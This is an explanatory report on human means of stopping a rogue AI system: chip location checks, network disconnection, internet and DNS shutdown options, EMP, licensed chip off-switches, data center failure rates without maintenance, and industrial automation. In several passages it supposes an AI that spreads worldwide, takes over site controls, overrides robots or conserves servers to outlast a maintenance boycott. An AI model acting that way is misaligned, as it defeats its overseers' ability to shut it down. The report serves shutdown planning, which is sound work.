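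A chip can also help prove its location. A server in a known place sends it a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. Several servers can narrow the location to a region, though not to a building. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

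The US Congress is considering adding the Chip Security Act, which includes a location requirement, to its annual defense bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the act's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) relayed an interview in which a sponsor of the act said that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips and a member of the association, had privately agreed that it could comply.

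The text that Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* covers only chips that go to or move within foreign countries, so it would not help anyone find hardware in the United States. The Commerce Department could choose periodic inspections instead of location signals, but Rehman objects that an owner who expects an inspection can move the chips beforehand.

### Disconnecting a site from the network

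If people know where a site is but cannot get its power cut quickly, they can try to cut its network links. Several telecom companies usually run fiber-optic cables into a large data center by separate routes, so that no single break isolates it. Staff can unplug the cables or switch off the routers in minutes. If the staff refuse, each telecom company can shut down its own line remotely, but officials would have to persuade or compel all of them.

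The servers keep computing after their network links are cut, but the system can no longer answer users or send commands to other computers, and nobody can copy it out over the network. Other customers in the building also lose service unless staff disconnect only particular racks.

Disconnecting a site also locks out the people who manage it remotely. In October 2021 a faulty maintenance command at Facebook severed the links between its data centers, and Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours. Engineers could not repair the fault remotely, so they had to go to the data centers and get through the physical security. Anyone planning to switch off an AI system by remote command would have to do it before cutting the links, or have somebody in the building.

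Operators can also slow a link instead of cutting it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes this as a way to prevent distributed training. Chips in a group of, say, 128 would keep fast connections to each other but have only a slow connection to the outside. That connection could carry text but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange during a training run.

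The same limit would delay anyone copying the model. At one megabit per second, copying a one-terabyte model off the site would take about three months, though the link could still carry thousands of words a second. A busy site would need a faster link, which would shorten the copying time in proportion. Operators could leave such a limit in place all the time, but it would not stop a system from doing harm through text alone.

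### Shutting down parts of the internet

If nobody knows where all the copies of an AI system are, a government might try to stop them from communicating. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considered whether the United States could shut down the whole internet for this purpose. The RAND paper assumes an AI system that has spread around the world and threatens an imminent catastrophe. It covers only measures with global reach that the United States might take alone and at short notice.

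The internet has no central switch. It consists of roughly 200,000 networks that announce to one another which addresses they can reach. Vermeer examined three ways to disrupt it.

| Target | Who would have to act | How soon it would work | What would still work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route announcements between networks | Nearly all the biggest backbone companies, most of them probably outside the US | Quickly, if they all acted together | Routes through smaller and private networks |
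| Root servers of the domain name system, which turns website names into numeric addresses | 12 organizations, nine of them based in the US | After about a day, when stored records expire | Connections that use the numeric addresses directly |
| Internet exchange points and undersea cables | Thousands of people at hundreds of sites worldwide | Too slowly for an emergency | Private links, satellites and connections within countries |

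Vermeer thinks the root servers of the domain name system (DNS) might be the most practical target, because only three operators are outside the United States, in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But shutting the servers down would hinder people more than software. "DNS is a solution to a human problem," Vermeer writes. People need names because, unlike programs, they cannot remember strings of numbers.

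Cutting cables would be more robust but far more work. The world has more than 1,000 active exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt a significant majority of traffic, but considers disconnecting everything physically impossible in the time available.

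Any of these measures would also disrupt banking, industrial control systems, traffic control, public safety and the armed forces. None would delete any copies of the AI system, so people would still have to find them and coordinate the search without the internet.

Disconnecting one country from the internet is easier than disconnecting the whole world. In January 2011 the Egyptian government ordered the country's internet providers to shut down, and most Egyptian networks dropped off the global internet in less than an hour. The outage lasted about five days and affected businesses as well as the protesters the government wanted to silence. A government with authority over a small number of providers could isolate copies of an AI system inside its borders in the same way. This would be much harder in the United States, which has thousands of providers.

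### Electromagnetic pulse and specialized AI

Vermeer also considered damaging the hardware without finding it first. A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that creates high voltages in wires and can burn out electronics. At its strongest, the pulse can put 500 volts across a wire one centimeter long.

But buildings weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding cuts its strength about tenfold, and some data centers have extra shielding. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a nearly full-strength pulse over about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 warheads, and a tenth of the world's land about 150. Nobody can know the effect on modern electronics without trying it.

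The pulse might disrupt power grids even if it left the chips unharmed, but this would be an extremely destructive way to cut the power. Other nuclear states might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate. If officials know which data centers to target, Vermeer thinks they would do better to cut the power to a site or a region.

Specialized AI programs would do less damage. One type would copy itself onto many computers and use up the processing power that the rogue system needs. Another would look for copies of the rogue system and delete them. Vermeer rates these as more likely to work than a pulse or an internet shutdown, but calls them highly speculative. A program under tight human control might lose to an opponent without such limits, although its operators could give it whole data centers to run on. If the program escaped control, people would have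 two systems to stop.

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable against a system that has spread worldwide, and that governments should plan together beforehand and focus on prevention. Governments that had prepared together could probably do more than the United States acting alone. RAND has started to rehearse such decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants played the president's top national security officials and recommended a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

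Vermeer's scenario also assumes a system that can function without human maintainers, so it leaves out the option of withholding their labor.

### Chips that need a license to run

A switch inside each chip could work without anyone knowing where the chip was. A chip that turned off when it received a signal would not be enough, because the signal may never reach a chip that is offline. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, therefore designed a chip that needs regular permission to run, much as Nitzberg suggested:

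1. A small circuit on the chip, called a security block, generates a random number.
2. The chip's owner sends the number to the authority that issues licenses.
3. The authority signs the number with a secret key. The signature is the license, and it works only for that number, so nobody can use it twice.
4. The security block checks the signature and adds to its usage allowance.
5. Each operation uses up a little of the allowance. When it runs out, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work, and the chip's calculations go wrong.

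The authority turns off the chips by no longer issuing licenses. Petrie leaves open who the authority would be, but suggests a national regulator or a group of countries.

Each chip would have thousands of security blocks, each controlling a small but essential function, such as addition. To use the chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging nearby circuits. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or half a percent of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100 chip. Petrie had earlier proposed a version that uses the security hardware already on chips. It would be quicker to introduce, but an attacker might need to break only one component.

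Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, so that a network failure would not stop legitimate users. Refusing a license could therefore take days to have an effect, much longer than opening a breaker. Chips would not need a permanent internet connection, since someone could carry the licenses to them on a storage device.

The allowance also starts at zero each time the chip is switched on. After a power cut, the owner could restore the electricity but could not run the model again until the authority issued new licenses.

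A refusal would stop everything on the affected chips, including work unrelated to the dangerous system. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) calls a complete shutdown too drastic for many threats and proposes slowing chips down when necessary. Ansari describes a similar RAND scheme in which a chip with an expired license drops to 1 percent of its normal performance.

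Petrie's design is better at preventing large-scale use than small-scale use. It is meant to stop anyone from using 10,000 or more chips without permission, mainly a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion. A secret training run would become very difficult, but someone who managed to unlock eight chips could still run a copy of a large model.

### Abuse, stolen keys and chips already sold

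Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a company statement from August 2025, calls built-in kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors." Nvidia points out that its chips also run in medical scanners and air traffic radar. The main precedent it cites is the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip with built-in access for the US government, in which security researchers found fundamental flaws.

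Petrie's main design differs from the Clipper Chip in that it stores no secrets on the chip, but Nvidia's worry about a single point of failure still applies to the authority that issues the licenses. Anyone who stole its secret key could issue unlimited licenses, so the off-switch would no longer work, and destroying every copy of the key would permanently disable the chips. Petrie suggests keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to sign each license.

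The signing rule would also determine who can stop the chips. If every government in an agreement has to sign, any one of them can shut down all the chips by refusing. If a majority is enough, a minority of governments cannot stop the chips. Ansari expects many states to reject a system that gives one authority this much power over them, and notes that nobody has designed a shared version in detail.

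The chips already in use have no security blocks, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that chips like these will stay in service for a substantial period even if new ones must have security blocks. Ansari cites an estimate that similar on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely enough. During those five and a half to eight years, a dangerous model could run on a few older chips.

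Ansari found no working prototypes of hardware off-switches. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rates hardware controls of this kind at low readiness and periodic data center inspections at high readiness. The Chip Security Act would not speed up the development of off-switches. Its text rules out any reading that would require a kill switch, according to *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by the AI safety advocacy group CAIS Action Fund.

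## How long would AI hardware run without human maintenance?

Withholding maintenance is a slow way to stop an AI system. If technicians stopped coming to a large data center that still had power, it would probably become unable to run its biggest training jobs within a few months, but some of its servers could keep running a trained model for years.

### What breaks and who repairs it

Most AI servers hold eight GPUs, the most common kind of AI chip, along with memory, drives, network cards, power supplies and cooling parts. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports the interruptions in a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. There were 2.3 a day for every 1,000 servers, and hardware caused 78 percent of them. Memory on the GPUs was the largest single cause, at 23 percent. Faults in devices on the servers' internal connections,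 mainly drives and GPUs, came next at 18 percent. Network switches and cables caused 5 percent. Another 6 percent came from maintenance and would not occur without it.

Memory was much less of a problem on older chips. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) found that the GPU memory in a University of Illinois computer was more than 30 times as reliable as the rest of the GPU hardware. Most of the study's data came from Nvidia's A100 and A40. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that memory errors are about three times as frequent on the newer H100.

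IBM's paper *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) reports that the company's own staff replace failed memory modules in its servers fairly quickly. When the links between GPUs or the board that holds them fails, the manufacturer usually has to fix or replace the system. IBM keeps about 10 percent of its servers as spares to cover the wait. Microsoft Research's *Future AI Infrastructure* reports that repairs in conventional data centers need many technicians and can take from hours to days.

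The Virginia legislature's research staff estimated in 2024 that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center employs about 50 people full time, roughly half of them contractors. Keeping one post staffed around the clock takes just over four people on 40-hour weeks, so only about 12 of the 50 would be on site at any moment. A few dozen people could therefore stop maintenance at a whole site by refusing to work, but the owner would need only a few dozen replacements to resume it.

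### How often a bigger cluster fails

A bigger cluster fails more often because it has more parts. At eight GPUs to a server, Meta's 32,000 GPUs make 4,000 servers, which works out to about nine interruptions a day. At the same rate per server, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, or 12,500 servers, would have about 29 a day, or one every 50 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues give a figure of one every 18 minutes. They don't explain the difference, and they call their figure an estimate in one place and production data in another.

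The figure of one failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs may come from older machines. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) used records from two Meta clusters of A100 GPUs to project a failure every 0.23 hours at 131,072 GPUs, which scales to one every 18 minutes at 100,000. The match could be a coincidence, but both papers come from Meta.

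Meta's hardware had also become more reliable by the time of the 32,000-GPU job. Its earlier training run for Llama 3, on up to 16,384 GPUs, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, according to Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026). That is 3.8 a day per 1,000 servers, or one every 30 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* uses a rate of one failure per 50,000 hours for each H100, which gives the same interval at that scale. Salpekar and colleagues credit the later improvement partly to taking faulty GPUs out of service quickly.

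New clusters tend to fail more often at first. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that on a cluster of around 2,000 chips, the longest run without a failure rose from 24 hours to 80 over five months of 2025. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes cutting the daily hardware failure rate from 2 percent to 0.1 percent. A new cluster of 100,000 GPUs might well have a failure about every 18 minutes at first and later approach one every 50 minutes.

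The network probably isn't the explanation. *MCCL* (2026) repeats an estimate that link failures alone would stop a job on 100,000 GPUs within half an hour if each network link lasted five years on average. But according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*, Alibaba measured a failure rate of 0.057 percent of links a month, about 29 times lower than a five-year lifetime implies. At that rate, a job of that size would have a link failure about every 13 hours.

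### Faults that software can clear

Many of these interruptions end without anyone touching a machine. Pattabiraman, Patel and Lin (2026), in *AIReSim*, a simulator of AI cluster failures, describe the usual sequence:

1. A server fails, and the job stops.
2. The scheduling software swaps in a spare server and reloads the last checkpoint.
3. Automatic tests try to repair the failed server.
4. If they don't succeed, a technician takes over.

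As example durations, Pattabiraman and colleagues give 30 minutes for the automatic repair and three days for the manual one.

A restart or reset often fixes a fault. The most frequent fault at IBM was a slowdown in a server's internal connections, and a reset fixed it at least 95 percent of the time. Lablup, which makes software for managing AI clusters, recorded 17 failures in 55 days on 63 servers. In ten of them a GPU reported an error code, and for each of those codes Nvidia recommends restarting the program, resetting the GPU or rebooting the server.

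Software cannot always identify the faulty server. At Meta, corrupted calculations caused 37 interruptions, which staff traced to seven servers, and some of the investigations took days. Lablup's automatic recovery restarted training in only four of 12 attempts, though people working by hand did worse. Much of this work is analyzing logs, so a capable AI system could probably do it without physically handling the hardware.

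Nobody in these studies counted exactly how many failures needed a person to handle a part. IBM's figures come closest.

### A fleet that nobody repairs

About 2 percent of IBM's servers crashed each month on average over two years, and 5 percent in the worst case. IBM counts only hardware failures that take down the whole server. It leaves out subtler faults, such as a single dead GPU or a failed network port, which slow a server or spoil its results. Most of the crashed servers needed a new or repaired part, so they would stay down without technicians.

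Meta's numbers are in the same range. Its hardware interruptions come to about 5.4 percent of servers a month, including those that a restart fixed. If Meta's servers broke down at IBM's average rate, a little over a third of those interruptions would have needed manual repair. The comparison is rough, because the companies used different chips and counted differently.

Suppose that every server crash is permanent. If 2 percent of the remaining servers fail each month, the share still working after *n* months is 0.98ⁿ, and half are gone after about 34 months. At 5 percent a month, half are gone in just under 14 months.

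| Time without repairs | Servers left at 2% a month | Servers left at 5% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 11,100 | 9,200 |
| 1 year | 9,800 | 6,800 |
| 2 years | 7,700 | 3,600 |
| 3 years | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| 5 years | 3,700 | 580 |
| 10 years | 1,100 | 27 |

The later rows are the least reliable because they assume a constant failure rate. Old hardware usually fails faster, which would shorten the fleet's life. But a few bad machines cause a large share of the problems. At Lablup's site, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators left a server out of a job. If the worst machines failed early, the survivors would last longer than the table suggests. An AI system could also extend the fleet's life by keeping most of the servers switched off and turning them on as others failed.

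Withholding repairs for ten years would shrink an AI system enormously but would not reliably stop it, because even 27 servers could run 27 copies of a large model.

### Why training stalls before serving does

Training is fragile because no GPU can start the next round of calculations until all have finished the last one. In one IBM job on 96 servers, a faulty power component slowed a single server, and the whole job ran almost three times slower until the team found the fault.

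At the largest scale, restarting after failures takes up much of the time. With 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues needed up to 10 minutes to restart after each failure. If a failure comes every 18 minutes, a 10-minute restart leaves 8 minutes for useful work, or 44 percent of the time. They split the GPUs into 12 groups of about 8,000 so that 11 groups could continue while one recovered. They calculated that this raises useful time to 80 percent.

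But this method needs a working server to replace each broken one. Once the spares run out, a job that needs a fixed number of servers stalls until some are repaired, which would not happen in an abandoned data center. A job that used every server except IBM's 10 percent reserve would run out of spares after two months at the higher failure rate and five months at the average one.

Operators, or an AI system that controlled the cluster, could then restart the job on fewer servers. A site that had lost half its servers would need at least twice as long for the same training run, and rivals with repair crews and new chips would pull ahead. So a maintenance boycott could slow an AI system's further development long before it stopped the system from working.

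Running a finished model is much less sensitive to breakdowns. If each server holds its own copy, a breakdown removes one copy and leaves the others running. Some companies spread a single model over hundreds of chips, and then one failure can stop all of them. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Huawei software that stops using the failed chip and continues with the rest. On 80 chips this took about 10 seconds, compared with 83 seconds for a full restart.

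If the failed chip held the only copy of some of the model's weights, a mixture-of-experts model can sometimes run without them. These models consist partly of many small networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each word. When Li and colleagues removed one thirty-second of the experts, accuracy barely fell, because the software sent the work to the next-best ones. They designed the method for one chip failing at a time, so it might not cope with years of accumulated losses.

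### Cooling and power could fail first

Servers break down one at a time, but a cooling failure can stop a whole hall. Cooling caused only 0.3 percent of Meta's interruptions, though people were maintaining Meta's cooling system. In the Dutch outage of July 2026, the chilled-water pumps did not restart until staff stepped in, so the hall would have stayed down without them.

Spare equipment delays this kind of failure but doesn't prevent it. Suppose a hall needs three of its four pumps, and each pump lasts five years on average. The first pump would fail after about 15 months and the second about 20 months later, so the hall would overheat after roughly three years. At IBM's average failure rate, nearly half of the servers would still be working when the overheating stopped them all. Clogged filters, a coolant leak or a failed controller could shut the hall down much sooner.

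Power equipment may fail sooner, especially at sites that generate their own electricity. The power swings of AI training wear out other equipment besides turbine shafts. Malik (2026) interviewed more than three dozen power experts for *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* and reported that operators sometimes had to replace batteries within months or even weeks. Turbines had cracked, and cranks had broken off gas engines. A person involved in financing data centers said that some were running only about 80 percent of the time.

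All of this happened at sites with maintenance crews. Gas engines that run around the clock also need fresh oil and spark plugs every few thousand hours, so a neglected engine might not last a year. A site with a grid connection avoids that problem but depends on the utility's repair crews instead.

A system could make its equipment last longer by doing less. Training causes the sharpest power swings, so a site that only served a finished model would put less strain on its batteries and turbines. A handful of air-cooled servers in a hall built for thousands might not overheat even with the chillers off. But many of the newest AI servers are liquid-cooled and would still need a working pump.

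### What robots can do so far

If machines could do the repairs, withholding human labor would matter much less. Since June 2025, Meta has been testing two dual-armed robots from Watney Robotics on cabling work in Altoona, Iowa, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which draws on reporting by *Wired*. At a site in Ohio, machines made by ABB push loose components back into place. Meta already regularly uses simpler robots to move heavy racks at some sites, including in Iowa and Virginia, according to Novara Media's *Meta Tests Robots That Could Replace Human Workers at Data Centres*. Other companies use four-legged robots to patrol their sites, but these only watch for trouble, according to Fortune (2026).

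The repair robots are still slower than technicians and work under supervision. Meta's inventory robots struggle with corners and loose cables, and their grayscale cameras cannot tell a green indicator light from a red one. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots can't yet handle the dense cabling of Nvidia's GB300 systems. Helen Oleynikova, who runs Exclaim Robotics, told *Wired* that there had been "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution."

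Microsoft has got further with cables, at least in the laboratory. Its researchers want to build data centers that maintain themselves, and they started with network connectors, which sit behind many thin, overlapping cables. *CRAFT*, the Microsoft robotics team's page, describes a robot that removed and replaced every connector on a switch for Nvidia's GB200, the generation before the GB300. In another test, one arm parted the cables with a tool modeled on chopsticks while a second arm plugged in a connector. Neither test involved replacing a GPU board, the repair that IBM mostly leaves to the manufacturer.

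One Meta worker told *Wired* that a successful cable-swapping robot could eliminate up to 80 percent of the work in some roles. Meta says the industry needs "more workers, not fewer," according to TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers*. Both could be true for a while, because Meta is building data centers quickly. But if each site needs fewer technicians, fewer people at that site can withhold their labor, even if the company employs more in total.

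### Robots at the off-switch

Meta is testing a robot arm made by Kinova that turns servers off and on again, and it already uses a small mechanical finger to press the power button on Mac minis and similar computers. Operators can normally restart a server over the network, and a technician walks to the machine when that fails. If a robot does this instead, the technician is no longer beside the machine and able to unplug it.

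Robots could make a shutdown easier. At a site with no staff, an operator hundreds of miles away could send one to unplug a particular rack, which would be faster than sending a technician and more precise than cutting the building's power. But this works only if the robot obeys the operator. An AI system that had taken over the site's controls could refuse the order, or use the robot to plug the rack back in.

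Even sliding a breaker out of its cabinet would be less secure, because a robot with enough strength and dexterity could put it back. Neither Meta nor Microsoft has shown a robot reinstalling a breaker. Owners could keep robots out of the electrical rooms, or control them through a separate network that the AI system cannot reach.

For now, the robots also need human help. Workers at Meta complain about how long the robots spend recharging, and people still have to move some of them between buildings by hand.

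## How much of industry and transport already runs without people on site?

Very few factories, mines or ports run without people, but a growing number run with nobody next to the machines. Some mining companies and ports have spent decades moving operators away from the equipment, while data center owners have only begun to test repair robots. The people who remain mostly make repairs, handle problems the machines can't, and watch screens. They can still stop the work, often with far fewer people than before. AI depends on these industries for its chips, generators, fuel and spare parts.

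### Degrees of automation

Companies use words like "automated," "unmanned" and "dark" loosely, so it is more useful to ask where the people are and how long the machines would keep running if everyone stopped work.

| Degree | Where the people are | If everyone stopped work |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted work | At the machine, which does the heavy or precise part | It stops at once |
| Semi-automated | Nearby, doing the steps the machine can't | It stops within minutes |
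| Remotely operated | In a control room, steering by video | It stops at once |
| Supervised autonomy | In a control room, stepping in when something goes wrong | It runs until the next problem |
| Lights-out operation | Elsewhere, except for setup and repair | It runs until materials run out or something breaks |

A crane that someone steers by video and a workshop that runs by itself all night both have nobody on site. But the crane stops when its operator stops working, while the workshop may keep going until morning or for weeks. The effect of a strike therefore depends more on how long the machines can run without an operator than on whether anyone is on site.

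The engineering association SAE International publishes an official scale of automation for road vehicles, from 0 to 5. A level 4 vehicle drives itself with no human ready to take over, but only in certain places or conditions. Factories have no equally common scale, so a claim such as "80 percent automated" has no standard meaning.

### Factories

Lights-out production is not new. *What Dark Factories Really Mean for the Future of Manufacturing*, an article by the consultancy ChoZan, dates the lights-out lines of the Japanese robot maker FANUC to 2001. Robots there build other robots and, by FANUC's account, can work unattended for up to 30 days.

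Most factories are nowhere near running without people on site. In 2024, Western Europe had 267 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, North America had 204 and Asia had 131, according to the International Federation of Robotics. The federation's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* counted a record 5 million industrial robots at work in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, including 354,000 in China and about 38,500 in the United States. The federation expects annual installations to reach 806,000 in 2029.

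The number of factory workers in China fell from about 115 million in 2013 to fewer than 85 million twelve years later, according to Bloomberg figures cited in Open Magazine's *Inside China's dark factories*. The magazine attributes the drop mainly to automation, though an aging population and the move of some production abroad probably contributed.

Much of the reporting on Chinese dark factories comes from state media, which have a reason to be enthusiastic, but their articles still give some idea of how many workers remain. Xinhua's *Smart manufacturing brings about AI-native factories in China* (2026) describes a site in Guangzhou where the appliance maker TCL has three dark factories, and where one unlit line produces an air conditioner every seven seconds. At its rival Gree, 80 percent automation cut the workforce on a 480-meter line from over 70 people to 20.

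For *探访“黑灯工厂”*, also a Xinhua article, 武 and 洪 (2026) visited a machine tool maker in Shenyang at ten at night and saw almost nobody. Driverless carts brought the workpieces, and robot arms loaded them. Previously, each worker looked after one or two machines and loaded them by hand. The company has converted only part of its business, three workshops, in this way. The article counts more than 56,000 "basic" smart factories in China, 9,000 "advanced" ones, 500 "excellent" ones and 15 in the top grade. ChoZan places full lights-out production in the top grade, which would make it extremely rare.

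The best-known example is the phone plant that the electronics company Xiaomi opened in Beijing in 2024. New Atlas reported that Xiaomi's chief executive, Lei Jun, said the plant had automated "100%" of its key processes. TechSpot repeated the claim that the plant could run around the clock with no people on the floor, but noticed a few staff in Lei's video, monitoring production from what he called the War Room.

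Later visits and reports found many more people:

- Xiaomi's own figure for the whole line is 81 percent automation, not 100.
- Schmidt, in *Factory visit at Xiaomi*, a February 2026 account of a tour at the company's invitation, gives the staff of one line as 220. Technicians respond to alarms, and people clean camera lenses under a microscope.
- Huy Duc (2026), in *Inside Xiaomi’s near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds*, adds that workers load components into the machines and move finished phones to packaging.
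- SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* calls the slogan of one phone per second an exaggeration. The planned annual output works out to one every 3.15 seconds.

Labor per phone still fell by roughly three quarters. Schmidt compares the line, which makes 600 phones an hour, with a conventional one that needed about 450 people to make 300. These are company figures, and Xiaomi did not let visitors take photographs inside.

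The 220 people could stop the line by walking out, because the machines would soon run out of components. At FANUC a walkout might take weeks to have an effect, and cutting off deliveries of parts might work sooner. An emergency stop button halts a machine at once, and the machine normally stays off until someone resets it by hand, but someone has to be there to press the button. Opening the gate in a robot's safety fence usually stops the robot too. Chip plants, which SlashGear lists among the most automated factories, depend heavily on the engineers who maintain the tools, so a walkout by those engineers would matter more than one by the workers who carry parts.

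### Mines

The mining company Rio Tinto runs much of its iron ore business in the Pilbara region of Western Australia from an operations center in Perth, about 1,500 kilometers away. Driverless trucks carry ore out of the pits. Since about 2019, trains well over two kilometers long have taken it to the coast with no driver on board. Staff in Perth plan the movements and respond when a truck stops for an obstacle it can't identify.

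China has caught up quickly. In May 2025, the state power company Huaneng put 100 driverless electric trucks to work at its Yimin coal mine in Inner Mongolia, which supplies a power station next door. The trucks have no cabs, so nobody can climb in and drive them. According to 武 and 洪, staff at an ore-processing plant of the steel company Ansteel control the whole process from a room two kilometers away, while robots patrol the machinery and sweep the floor.

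At mines with driverless trucks, people still commonly operate the excavators that fill the trucks, set explosives, maintain the roads, change tires and repair engines. Any of these groups of workers could stop production by refusing to work, although stockpiled ore would keep trains and ships supplied for a while.

People who work near driverless trucks often carry a radio device that stops every truck within range. Cutting off fuel would also stop the trucks, because a large diesel haul truck needs refilling about once a day. At Yimin, the equivalent would be cutting off the electricity supply, and the mine and the power station there depend on each other.

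### Ports

Rotterdam opened the first automated container terminal in 1993, with driverless vehicles to carry the containers and automatic cranes to stack them. At another terminal there, opened in 2015, people in an office operate the cranes that lift containers on and off ships. The port of Qingdao followed in 2017 and said nine people could do the work of 60 in unloading a ship. Tianjin has combined remotely operated cranes with driverless electric trucks since 2021.

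Counts like Qingdao's cover the people running the machines, but probably not the mechanics or the lashers, who fasten containers to the ship and release them. When a few hundred lashers in Rotterdam went on strike in October 2025, container handling at one of the most automated ports in the world largely stopped for several days. The cranes still worked, but they can't lift a container until someone unfastens it.

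American ports use less automation. *Port Infrastructure* (2024), from GAO, the research agency that serves Congress, found some automation at all ten of the largest container ports, but this includes software that only tracks containers. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Automated Terminals in the United States* counts six automated terminals in 2025, or 7.1 percent of the total. The three on the West Coast are "fully automated," meaning that machines move containers from the ship's side to the yard and stack them there, but the definition leaves out the cranes that load and unload the ship. On the East Coast, only the stacking in the yard is automated.

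People still do the repairs at these terminals. The 2023 West Coast labor contract set how many mechanics would work at them, according to S&P Global.

### Trucks and warehouses

Road freight has barely begun to run without drivers. In May 2025 the company Aurora began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston with no driver, the first such service with heavy trucks on US public highways. Within weeks it put an observer back in the cab because the truck's manufacturer asked for one. The driverless fleet had a few vehicles, while about two million Americans drive heavy trucks for a living. Another company, Kodiak, has been running driverless trucks on private roads in the West Texas oilfields, where there is much less traffic. In China, thousands of small driverless vans deliver parcels.

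Aurora's remote staff can give guidance when a driverless truck meets an unclear situation, but they don't steer it. People at the terminals inspect, fuel and load the trucks. US rules require the driver of a stopped truck to put out warning triangles, so Aurora had to ask permission to use flashing lights on the cab instead. Truck drivers could cut off a data center's diesel deliveries within days. They will keep that ability as long as most tankers have drivers, which looks like many years.

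Warehouses still employ many people alongside their robots. Amazon announced its millionth robot in mid-2025, when it employed about 1.5 million people. The robots mostly sort packages and bring shelves to workers, who pick out the goods. When workers at a single site refuse to work, the effect is small because the company can send orders through other sites. When the Teamsters union struck at several Amazon sites in December 2024, Amazon said that its operations were unaffected. Rerouting goods around a port is much harder, which is one reason dockworkers have been much more successful.

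### The 2025 dockworkers' contract

In October 2024, members of the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) struck for three days at ports from Maine to Texas, their first coastwide strike since 1977, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. That article counts 20,000 strikers, while Fortune (2025) reported 45,000. The two counts may include different port jobs, since the contract covers 24,000 container workers, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*.

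The strikers went back to work after employers offered to raise top pay from $39 to $63 an hour over six years, but the two sides gave themselves until January 15, 2025 to settle the dispute over automation. They reached a deal a week before the deadline. In February nearly 99 percent of the union members who voted approved it, according to Fortune.

The full text is in the *Master Contract* signed by the union and the employers' group, the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX). The contract runs until September 30, 2030.

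| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fully automated terminals and container equipment | Banned, if "devoid of human interaction" |
| Ship-to-shore cranes | No remote operation at any port |
| New yard cranes | Remote operation allowed, but at least one operator per machine when serving ships and trucks together |
| Other new technology | Employer and union agree on staffing first, or an arbitrator decides |
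| Breaches | $10,000 a day after an audit finds one; the union may withhold labor from an employer that won't acknowledge it |

An employer that wants new equipment has to notify the union before buying it. Local negotiations can take 120 days, a joint committee then has 30 days, and the case can take another 30 days to reach an arbitrator, who has 30 days to decide. A dispute over a machine could therefore last seven months or more.

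The rules on cranes protect workers' ability to strike as well as their jobs. An operator in a cab above the ship is hard to replace at short notice because the employer needs another trained person at that port. If operators controlled the cranes from an office, that office could be in another state, and a replacement would not have to be at the port.

The yard cranes were the hardest issue. They run on rails and stack containers much more densely than older equipment. According to Maritime Professional, they can rearrange the stacks overnight with little human involvement, but people still use joysticks to place containers on trucks. During a strike, the cranes could keep rearranging the stacks, but no containers would leave the yard.

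### The employers' case for automating

USMX's *How Port Modernization Is Critical to Supporting the Future* (2024) argues that most ports have no land left, so they can only grow by packing more containers into the same space. One terminal that could handle at most 775,000 containers nearly doubled its volume after installing rail-mounted cranes, and its daily workforce rose from about 600 to nearly 1,200. gCaptain reported that one terminal increased its capacity by 46 percent on the same footprint. On the West Coast, the union accepted automation in 2008 in return for better benefits. The Pacific Maritime Association (2025), the employers' group there, reports that paid hours grew more than twice as much at automated terminals as at others between 2015 and 2021.

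The union replied that the yard cranes already do 95 percent of their work without a person, and asked how long employers would leave the last few feet to humans, according to a statement printed in Railway Age's *Rail-Mounted Gantry Cranes at Center of Port Labor Talks Impasse*. SupplyChainBrain reported that the union also denied that the cranes are more productive and said manufacturers could design human-operated equipment that matches their density.

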